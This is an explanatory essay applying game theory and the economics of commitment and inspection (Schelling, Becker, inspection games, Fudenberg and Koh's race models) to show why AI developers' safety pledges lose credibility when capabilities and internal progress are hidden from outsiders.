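# Why AI Safety Pledges Lose Value When Capabilities Are Hidden

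## Safety pledges, hidden capabilities and the basic terms

An AI safety pledge is a public promise to take or avoid specified actions as AI systems become more capable. Both companies and governments make such pledges. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), for example, developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. According to the UK government, 16 companies agreed to the commitments, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

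Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and it has just trained a model that might. Only the company has a copy, and its own staff choose the tests, run them and read the results. If the results are alarming and the company carries on anyway, outsiders see nothing, just as they would if the results were reassuring. They know this in advance, so they have little reason to rely on the promise. This also hurts careful companies, because one that tested thoroughly and found no danger has no easy way to show outsiders that it differs from a careless one.

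Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from economists and strategists, who worked on its parts decades before there were AI capabilities to hide.

### Commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling built much of his account of bargaining on the idea that a party can gain by limiting its own later choices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of the book, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's true limit and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he says he cannot go above $16,000, and the seller must accept that price or lose the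 sale.

The seller has to know about the bet. If the buyer keeps it secret, the seller will keep asking for $19,000, the buyer can no longer afford to agree, and he loses a good purchase. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the starker case of "chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no choice but to swerve, but doing it unseen only makes a crash more likely. Both tactics are meant to create a credible commitment, which is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off (the bet) or is impossible (the steering wheel).

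Schelling observed that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. He pointed to a company's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would struggle to borrow money. A developer that hopes its rivals will hold back in return for its own restraint, or that a government will leave it unregulated, similarly needs a way to ensure that it would be worse off if it broke its promise.

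According to Schelling, enforcing a promise requires an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. With disarmament in mind, he concluded that even guaranteed punishment would achieve nothing if a breach could go undetected. Likewise, a party stakes its reputation on a promise only if the public learns both what it promised and what it then did. AI developers readily publish their promises, but their later conduct is much harder to see.

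Vague terms can undermine a promise even when the conduct it covers is public. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not decided what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check afterwards whether a given sum included a reward or a penalty. Schelling remarked that the plan lacked plausibility. A promise to pause at a "dangerous" level of capability has the same defect if the developer has not defined "dangerous".

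### Time inconsistency

A developer that meant its promise may later want to break it, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the standard explanation. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build on a certain flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are built, it will be better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build there, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

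Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this example considers the whole future at every step and picks the best course from where it stands. The plan fails because the best course changes, not because the government is short-sighted. The government does best to rule out protection ex ante, before the pledge becomes hard to keep, but to provide it ex post, once the pledge has become hard to keep, and everyone can foresee the switch. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

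A promise to pause works in much the same way. When a developer makes the promise, it gives up little and may win the trust of customers, staff and regulators. When the time comes to pause, the developer has paid for the training, its rivals are close behind, and a risk that seemed clear when the promise was written now depends on a disputed test result. Its managers may sincerely conclude that it is now better to continue.

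The remedy named in the 1977 paper's title is a rule that removes the later choice. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from a regional bank of the US central banking system, gives the bluntest version for the flood plain, which is never to provide flood relief. A law against building there would also work. Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by cancelling the patent and letting everyone use the idea, but hardly anyone proposes this because it would discourage the next inventor. Patents have an advantage that AI pledges lack, because a patent's owner would soon know if a government cancelled it.

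*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes an equilibrium, in the mathematician John Nash's sense, as a complete prediction of how the parties will act. In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own conduct, given what the others are doing. One example is the case where people build houses and levees follow. Another is the case where outsiders give a pledge no weight and the developer does not pause, because it would get no credit for an expensive pause that nobody could see.

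### Hidden information and hidden action

The thing hidden from outsiders may be a fact or an action. Kenneth Arrow (1984) drew this distinction in *The Economics of Agency* for dealings in which one person, the agent, acts and another, the principal, is affected by the result.

Hidden action is a choice that others cannot see. A patient cannot check how diligent a doctor has been, or reliably judge it from the outcome, since some patients recover under careless doctors and some die under careful ones. Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows. A person buying life insurance may have reasons to expect an early death that the insurer cannot discover. With hidden information, the principal may watch everything the agent does and still not know whether it was right. Much of the literature uses the insurers' terms, moral hazard for hidden action and adverse selection for hidden information.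 Arrow thought these terms fitted only special cases.

A promise to pause can fail because outsiders cannot see what a model can do, or because they cannot see whether training has stopped. Suppose a developer trains its next model in full public view, with every machine accounted for. If it alone knows that the model has crossed the threshold, nobody else can tell that the training is a breach. In another case, the test results are public and alarming, and the developer announces a pause, but it may go on training in a data centre that no outsider visits. Outsiders would need to test the model themselves to reveal a danger that the developer had kept quiet in the first case, while in the second an inspector who counted the running machines might establish that training had stopped. Neither check can replace the other, because testing does not show whether training has stopped and counting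 machines does not show what the model can do.

Hidden action can also create ignorance. A developer that suspects a bad result can skip the test or run it half-heartedly, and then nobody, including the developer, learns the fact the pledge depends on. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a developer has kept its pledge, because it may break the pledge for years without an accident, just as a careless doctor may go years without harming a patient.

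Both forms of concealment are distinct from time inconsistency. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, lists information asymmetries and commitment problems as separate risk factors but notes that such factors can overlap. In the flood plain example, nobody hides anything and the promise still fails. With AI pledges, much of the damage comes from the two problems occurring together. The usual remedy for time inconsistency is a penalty that makes breaking the promise worse than keeping it, but nobody can penalize a breach that nobody detects.

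### Three kinds of pledge

The Seoul text contains a threshold pledge, also called an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated precaution once a model reaches a stated capability. Several companies have written more detailed pledges of this kind into their own safety policies. Outsiders need to know what the model can do to tell whether such a pledge applies yet, and they also need to see what the developer did next to tell whether the developer has kept it.

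A disclosure pledge is a promise to tell others something, such as the results of a test. According to the UK government, the Seoul signatories agreed to publish frameworks setting out how they would measure their models' risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines earlier promises, made in 2023, which included reporting what models can do and sharing information with governments and other companies. A company breaks this kind of promise by leaving something out, and readers rarely notice the omission unless they already know what the company could have reported.

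A pacing pledge is a promise to hold development to the speed at which safety measures advance. Its opposite is racing, or developing at full speed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and made clear that he did not mean a halt to training.

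Pacing is a matter of degree, so no single event shows that a developer has broken its pledge. Schelling expected such bargains to need somewhat arbitrary limits, as when an employer treats a certain loss of stock as evidence of theft. Pacing also depends heavily on rivals. The employees' statement describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that slows down cannot tell whether it is doing so alone if it cannot see how fast the others are moving.

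### How capabilities stay hidden

The simplest way to keep a capability hidden is not to release the model. An internal model is one that its developer has not released but may be using. Outsiders can study released models but must guess how far ahead the internal ones are. Some of this secrecy is a precaution against theft. The AI Seoul Summit commitments include strong security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model.

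A developer that reports on a model still chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model to show its full ability, and which results to publish, so it can mislead without stating anything false. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes self-reporting as the only check on the leading developers' voluntary commitments, and adds that the developers revise those commitments unilaterally. That judgement dates from April 2026, before Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access. It still applies to any pledge that rests on the developer's own account, because the same company writes the pledge, measures its own compliance and can change the wording.

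Redaction is more candid because readers can see that something is missing. But a blacked-out passage may contain a trade secret, an embarrassing test result or instructions that would help an attacker, and readers cannot tell which.

Governments can go further and classify a whole programme, keeping even its existence secret. Schelling considered a nation known to be close to an irresistible weapon for surprise attack. The nation might have good reason to renounce the weapon, since a desperate enemy could otherwise strike first while it still had the chance. Schelling thought it should do so "if there is any possible way", but finding a way is hard because an enemy that cannot see inside the laboratories would learn little from an announcement. The enemy would want verification, the collection and judgement of evidence that the nation was keeping its pledge, before its own chance to strike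 had passed.

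## What a pledge is worth when a breach can be hidden

An inspector can hold a party to its pledge without catching every breach, as long as it catches enough of them that a breach is not worth the risk. Gary Becker built the economics of law enforcement on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence if, given the chance of conviction, they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to keep a pledge.

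### The detection condition

Suppose that breaking a pledge is worth G to a developer if nobody finds out, perhaps because it gets a product to market sooner. If somebody does find out, the developer loses L compared with getting away with it. L includes fines, lost customers, stricter regulation and any part of the gain that the developer has to give up. If the chance of detection is p, the breach brings the developer G − pL on average. It therefore keeps the pledge if

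p × L ≥ G

If a developer gains 10 by breaking a pledge and loses a total of 40 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 25% to deter a breach. At 10%, the developer expects to lose only 4, so it comes out 6 ahead on average. Anyone who knows these figures should expect it to break the pledge, even if it was sincere when it made it.

In theory, a heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. If a loss of 100 is enough to deter a breach when the chance of detection is 10%, a loss of 1,000 is enough when the chance is 1%. In Becker's model, cautious offenders respond more to the severity of punishment than to the chance of conviction. Only offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, although Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe this of offenders in general. A cautious company might therefore keep a pledge because of a small chance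 of ruin. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and a government that relies on a developer's models may hesitate to ruin it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applied the condition to a pause in AI development agreed by two rival countries. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the agreement, and discovery lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, so the chance of detection must be at least about 32% to deter cheating. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and had no evidence to estimate them from.

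The penalty in this example comes entirely from the rival's decision to restart, since no court or treaty body imposes one. The rival will restart only if that is better for it than waiting, which is true here because restarting yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. If a two-sided race were so dangerous that the rival preferred to wait, the threat to restart would not be credible, and even certain detection would not deter a breach.

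A deterrent can also be adequate by this standard and still leave a country badly exposed. At 32% detection, a secret advance succeeds 68% of the time. The agreement holds because cheating leaves a country no better off on average, so it depends on the other side having roughly the payoffs in the model. A country that would accept no more than a 10% chance of a successful secret advance needs 90% detection. Even then the pause may never begin, because racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, meaning that neither side gains by pausing if it expects the other to advance.

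In the condition, p is the chance of detection on the route a violator would choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator needs to get past only one part of a verification system and will normally pick the weakest. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and a 10% chance of finding an undeclared data centre. Then p is close to 10%, unless the secret site costs so much that the violator would rather risk using the declared one.

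A violator can also spend money to lower the chance of detection. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that when offenders can do this, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. If the developer with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 can cut the chance of detection from 30% to 10% by hiding its work, its expected loss falls from 12 to 4, and the breach is profitable as long as hiding costs less than 6. Doubling the loss to 80 lowers that threshold to 2. But it also gives a developer that breaches more reason to hide, because hiding then cuts the expected loss by 16 instead of 8.

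Penalties for concealment itself have a similar weakness. The legal article *Detection Avoidance* argues that they encourage offenders to hide less, but also to take more care over whatever hiding they still do.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. Suppose inspectors wrongly find a breach with probability f when the developer has kept its pledge, and the developer then suffers the same loss as a real violator. Keeping the pledge no longer guarantees safety, and the condition becomes

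(p − f) × L ≥ G

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of detection in the example must rise from 25% to 35%. Vague wording in the pledge makes this worse, because critics will accuse a careful developer almost as often as a careless one. The difference between the chance of detection (p) and the false-alarm rate (f) then shrinks towards zero, and no penalty is large enough to make the pledge worth keeping.

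### A threshold that only the developer can see

If only the developer can tell when a threshold pledge has come due, the pledge's expected value to everyone else is

chance the model passes the threshold × chance the developer admits it × chance the developer then keeps the pledge × benefit of the precaution

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model crosses the threshold, a 90% chance that the developer admits it, and a 90% chance that the developer then takes the promised precaution, which would bring a benefit of 100. The pledge is then worth 24.3, not far below the 30 it would be worth if the developer were certain to admit the crossing and act. If the chance of admission falls to 20%, with everything else unchanged, the value drops to 5.4. Even if the developer were certain to act after admitting the crossing, the pledge would be worth only 6.

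A record of kept promises can therefore mislead. A developer may have taken every precaution it said was needed, but acknowledged the need in only a fifth of the cases where it existed. If the developer never tested properly, it could have missed the other cases without lying.

A developer also has more reason to hide that it has crossed the threshold when the precaution it would then have to pay for is more expensive. A stricter pledge can therefore be worth less than a milder one if outsiders cannot see the crossing. Suppose a stricter pledge raises the benefit from 100 to 150, but the extra expense cuts the chance of admission from 90% to 50%. The pledge's value falls from 24.3 to about 20.

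### What silence tells a rival

Most of the time a rival hears no announcement and has to decide what to make of that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Write a for the chance that a developer admits crossing the threshold, and assume that nobody announces a crossing that has not happened. With a starting belief of 30%, the chance that a silent developer has crossed is

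0.3 × (1 − a) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − a) + 0.7]

For example, if 300 out of 1,000 models pass the threshold and developers admit 90% of the crossings, they announce 270 and keep quiet about 30. The rival hears nothing about 730 models, of which 30 have passed, so silence lowers its estimate of the chance that a model has passed from 30% to about 4%. If developers admit only 20% of the crossings, they keep quiet about 240. The rival then hears nothing about 940 models, of which 240 have passed, so its estimate falls only to about 26% and it learns almost nothing from silence.

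A developer benefits from being candid only if its rival knows it is candid. Suppose half of all developers would admit a crossing 90% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. A rival that cannot tell which kind it faces has to use the average, 55%, for both.

| Chance of admission, as the rival sees it | Value of the pledge | Rival's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (known to be candid) | 24.3 | 4% |
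| 55% (could be either) | 14.9 | 16% |
| 20% (known to be secretive) | 5.4 | 26% |

The candid developer's silence should lower the rival's estimate of the chance of a crossing to 4%, but it lowers it only to 16%. If the rival speeds up whenever that estimate is above 10%, it will race against a candid developer whose model is harmless. The secretive developer gets credit for a pledge worth 14.9 when its own is worth 5.4, so the candid developer subsidises it, much as healthy customers subsidise sick ones in life insurance.

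A public denial does not help, because a secretive developer can issue the same denial just as easily. Openness also becomes harder to justify inside the company, because the developer bears all the harm from each admission, while the improvement in the average benefits every developer that the rival cannot tell apart from it.

### Inspection games

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose how often to look, and the party they inspect takes that choice into account. Game theorists have studied such contests, called inspection games, since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the first wave of research focused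 on a nuclear test ban, and later waves followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the more far-reaching arms treaties of the 1980s and 1990s. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing, insurance and pollution.

A simple version uses the same developer, which gains 10 from an unseen breach. If an inspector catches the breach, the developer ends up 30 worse off than if it had complied, so getting caught again leaves it 40 worse off than getting away with it. The inspector counts each inspection as a loss of 2, an unseen breach as a loss of 30, and a breach caught early as a loss of 10.

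| | Developer keeps the pledge | Developer breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | Inspector −2, developer 0 | Inspector −12, developer −30 |
| Inspector does not look | Inspector 0, developer 0 | Inspector −30, developer +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the developer complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the developer breaks the pledge, and the inspector wants to start again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The inspector checks 25% of the time, the same rate as in the detection condition, and the developer breaks the pledge 10% of the time.

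Some cheating persists because an inspector who expected none would have no reason to pay for inspections. A harsher penalty does not reduce it, because the developer's rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs and benefits, which stay the same. If the total loss from getting caught doubles to 80, the inspector needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time, but the developer still cheats 10% of the time.

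The inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance, a strategy called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended a result on this strategy that Michael Maschler published in 1966. The inspector announces the rate and decides when to inspect using a random device that the other side can check, such as a roulette wheel. In the example the rate is still 25%, but the developer now always complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 3 to 0.5, and the developer is no worse off. At exactly 25% the developer is indifferent between complying and breaching, so the inspector could make compliance the better choice by inspecting slightly more often.

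The gain comes from removing the inspector's later choice of whether to inspect. Once the developer is complying, each inspection looks like a waste of 2, so the inspector is tempted to skip it. This gives the inspector its own time-inconsistency problem, which the roulette wheel solves only if the developer can see that the inspector follows its result. A government that promises regular checks on AI companies and then cuts the inspectors' budget has also broken a pledge, and the companies will notice before the public does.

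*Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) models inspections that sometimes miss a violation. When both sides choose at the same time, no equilibrium guarantees compliance. An inspector who credibly announces a strategy first can guarantee it, generally to the benefit of both sides, but only if the chance that an inspection finds a violation is above a threshold. In an example where the required chance of detection is 25%, an inspection that catches half of all violations must take place half the time. If it catches only a fifth of them, even constant inspection is not enough. An inspector who visits an AI developer every day but cannot measure what its models can do may likewise be unable to guarantee compliance.

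Dresher's limit on the number of inspections also matters. Suppose there are two periods, one inspection and a developer that wants to cheat once, and the inspector wins 1 for catching the breach and loses 1 for missing it. If the inspector always waits for the second period, the developer cheats in the first. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, the developer sees this and cheats in the second. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should inspect in the first period a third of the time, and the developer should cheat in that period a third of the time. The developer then gets away with a breach four times in nine and is caught one time in nine.

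Leadership does not fully remove this difficulty. In von Stengel's version with a committed inspector, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain, then breaks the rule in every later period in which it has something to gain. Both sides can therefore foresee that an agreement with a fixed number of inspections will weaken after the last one, which gives the inspector good reason to hold one in reserve.

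These models may exaggerate how much parties cheat. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that the inspected side behaves legally in the vast majority of real cases. This could be because inspectors have committed themselves successfully, because most parties never wanted to cheat, or because inspectors miss most of the cheating.

### Voluntary commitments backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion about pledges. In its model, two developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. A developer can work safely at a speed of 1, or avoid the extra cost of safety and work faster, at a speed of 1.5 in the main example. Unsafe work risks a disaster that would wipe out the developer's winnings. The model is evolutionary, meaning developers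 tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most, and the researchers calculated which strategies would be most common in the long run.

Without pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 33%, the two developers are better off when both work unsafely, and they do. If it is above about 78%, safe work prevails. Between those levels, they would be better off if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one. A pledge could help in this middle range.

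Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely, with the promise binding only if both make it. Some developers promise and keep their word, and some of these also punish a partner that cheats. Others promise and cheat. The rest refuse to promise and work safely or unsafely without penalty. Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and may also slow the developer that imposes it.

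In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers are those that keep their promises and punish cheats. They work unsafely with any partner that refuses to promise, so a refuser cannot exploit them. At higher risks, developers that work safely without any promise become the most successful. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution has similar results, though a smaller penalty is less effective in the middle range.

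Making pledges voluntary helps when risk is low, because punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a developer pledged to avoid it, can prevent developers from taking risks they would collectively prefer to take. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but their measure of welfare counts only the developers' own costs and winnings, and a disaster in their model harms nobody outside the race. If it could harm outsiders, unsafe work would be in the common interest at fewer levels of risk, and the case for letting developers opt out would be weaker.

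The model also assumes that every breach is seen, so p in the detection condition is 100%. After a round of unsafe work, the partner or the institution can slow down the developer that cheated. The results therefore support pledges that combine a penalty with a clear view of what each developer is doing. AI companies' promises about unreleased models often lack that clear view.

As a rough calculation, suppose others notice unsafe work in only one round out of ten and slow the cheat down for one round each time. The cheat's average speed is then 1.4, compared with the safe developer's 1, and it falls to 1 only when others notice half of the unsafe rounds. Poor detection should therefore have much the same effect as the weak punishment that let cheats survive in the original model. Han and colleagues suggest strengthening the punishment by damaging a cheat's public reputation, but that also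 depends on detection.

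## How delay in seeing a rival's progress undoes mutual restraint

In a technology race, a developer can gain from breaking a pledge even if others are certain to find out, as long as they find out late enough. It keeps whatever lead it built before they noticed. The detection condition doesn't account for this delay, because it covers only whether others discover a breach. The detection lag is the time between a change in a party's capability or conduct and the moment others learn of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out how long this lag can be before two rivals can no longer hold each other to a slower pace.

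### Racing and pacing in full view

In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety stands for the state of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or for how well prepared institutions are. It advances at a constant speed g that neither firm controls. If g is 0.5, safety improves half as fast as the capability of a racing firm.

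There is no danger while both firms are at or below the safety threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. For example, a constant hazard of 0.8 means a 55% chance of disaster within one unit of time. If the leader pauses, the danger continues until safety catches up.

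Each firm cares only about its own profit, which grows at rate α when the firm races and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival races. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both race, they get ahead of safety, and their profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster happens. If both pace, developing at speed g, they stay level with safety and face no risk, but their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's growth. A firm that races while its rival's speed stays the same gains more, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem compares these two gains with the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise as the race goes on.

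| Effective hazard | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two figures | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, a firm does better by always racing than by always pacing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, a leading firm does better by pacing for a while, even against a rival that always races, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race.

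In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448, a small difference but enough to make it race.

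The firms can solve this problem with a threat. Each firm paces until the other stops pacing, then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing and the hazard never rises above the upper figure in the table. A firm that stops pacing gets no head start, because its rival sees the change and responds at once.

### A lead built out of sight

Next, they suppose that each firm keeps its newest model internal for a fixed time L before making it public. The model earns profits and creates risk only once it is public. Each firm knows its own current progress but sees its rival's progress only after a delay of L.

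A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing advances at speed 1 while its rival continues at speed g. By the time the rival notices, after a delay of L, the firm has a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now at full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh write B(L) for the payoff from breaking away like this. With a constant hazard λ, their formula reduces to

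B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) ÷ k + e^(−kL) ÷ (k + β(1 − g)), where k = r − α + βg + λ

The first term is the profit while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit after the rival starts to race from behind. A longer lag extends the first period and increases the permanent lead, so B(L) always rises with L. Pacing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)), whatever the lag. The two payoffs are equal at L*, the longest lag at which pacing can last.

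How much the lag matters depends on the risk:

- **Low risk.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag. The firms would rather race even if they could see everything, so transparency cannot help.
- **Intermediate risk.** Pacing survives if the lag is no longer than L*, and fails if it is longer.
- **High risk.** If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing survives at every lag. A firm would rather pace even if its rival would never find out that it was racing.

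The result for intermediate risk also requires the hazard to stay below (1 − g)α however far the firms run ahead of safety. This condition ensures that a firm that discovers a breach wants to race, so its threat to do so is credible. If the hazard can rise higher, the proof still shows that pacing fails when B(L) exceeds the value of pacing, but it does not show that pacing survives otherwise.

This example is worked out from the formula and does not come from the paper. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.8. The hazard is then in the middle range, from 0.5 to 1.0, and pacing is worth 0.400.

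| Detection lag | Payoff from breaking away |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.2 | 0.386 |
| 0.35 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 |
| Never detected | 0.435 |

L* is therefore about 0.35 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The model does not tie this unit to months or years.

If the lag is 0.5, each firm can get 0.410 by breaking away, so neither keeps pacing. Both race and get 0.357, about 11% less than if they had both paced. Pacing carried no risk of disaster, but racing brings a 55% chance of it in the first unit of time after the public models pass the safety threshold, and disaster is certain eventually. This danger barely affects the firms' payoffs because they count only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

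With the other numbers unchanged, L* rises from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.61 at 0.9. It also depends heavily on g, the speed of safety progress. With the hazard back at 0.8, L* falls to 0.15 if g is 0.4, while pacing survives at any lag if g is 0.6. When safety advances faster, pacing firms give up less growth, so they gain less by cheating. Spending on safety research could therefore partly make up for poor monitoring.

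A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. If two firms start level and only one slows down, that firm loses profit without reducing the danger. But shortening the lag never makes pacing harder in this model, so firms may gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example to evaluators embedded in the company.

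*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players in a repeated game can still cooperate despite observation delays if they use delayed-response strategies, which means waiting long enough before responding to each other. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The AI race differs from that game because a cheat's lead lasts, whereas one round of cheating in the repeated game does not change what the players can earn in the next.

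### When nobody notices that a firm has stopped

A lag can also hurt a firm that holds back, because its rival may not find out in time to hold back too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem. In its model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

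If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. At some point, the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and does not learn when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses profit to its advancing rival and remains exposed to the disaster it was trying to avoid.

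If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop also exist, so slow news allows the worst outcome without forcing it. In the paper's main example, the hazard is constant and high enough that each firm would stop at once if it knew the other had. The average delay at which endless racing becomes an equilibrium is then

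(λ − α + β) ÷ (r × α)

With the paper's values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the longest tolerable delay is 15 units of time. That is very long, since a race with a hazard of 1 lasts one unit on average before disaster. At that delay, a firm that stops first has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before disaster. It still breaks even because stopping together is worth 10 times its current profit rate, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Less patient firms can tolerate less delay. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, the limit falls to 1.5 units.

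Faster news rules out endless racing in this example, but each firm would still like the other to stop first. The firm that stops second keeps advancing until it learns that the other has stopped, so it ends up ahead. When news is fast, this advantage is too small to justify waiting long for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions on risk and competition, the firms' expected overrun of the limit shrinks towards zero roughly in line with the average delay.

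### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

All of this assumes that each firm is sure its rival would respond to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh next allow that a rival may be "crazy", meaning it never stops whatever it learns. Its leaders might simply not believe in the danger. With enough doubt about whether the rival is crazy, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact willing to stop. Such doubt can therefore be more damaging than slow news, which on its own leaves a good equilibrium available.

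Two firms that are willing to stop racing can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news makes it easier to go first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when that proof arrives sooner.

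The table applies the paper's formulas and the values above to a case where each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Payoffs are multiples of the firm's current profit rate. A willing rival stops on the agreed date under the first two choices, but under the other two it races until it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
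|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 3.3, each firm does better by stopping on the agreed date than by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so the agreement can hold. When the delay falls to 1.0, waiting is better. Both firms then wait, so no proof ever comes, and neither wants to stop first because racing forever is better. When the delay falls to 0.33, stopping first is better than racing forever, so early stopping becomes possible again. Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping disappears when the average delay drops below about 2.3 and returns when it drops below about 0.56.

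Shortening the delay only partly restores restraint. Under the paper's formula, two firms that are both willing to stop have up to a 66% chance of racing forever at a delay of 0.33, each hoping that the other will stop first. Even with no delay, this chance can be as high as 30%. Greater trust helps much more. If each firm believes there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the chance of an endless race is at most 1.5%, even at a delay of 1.0.

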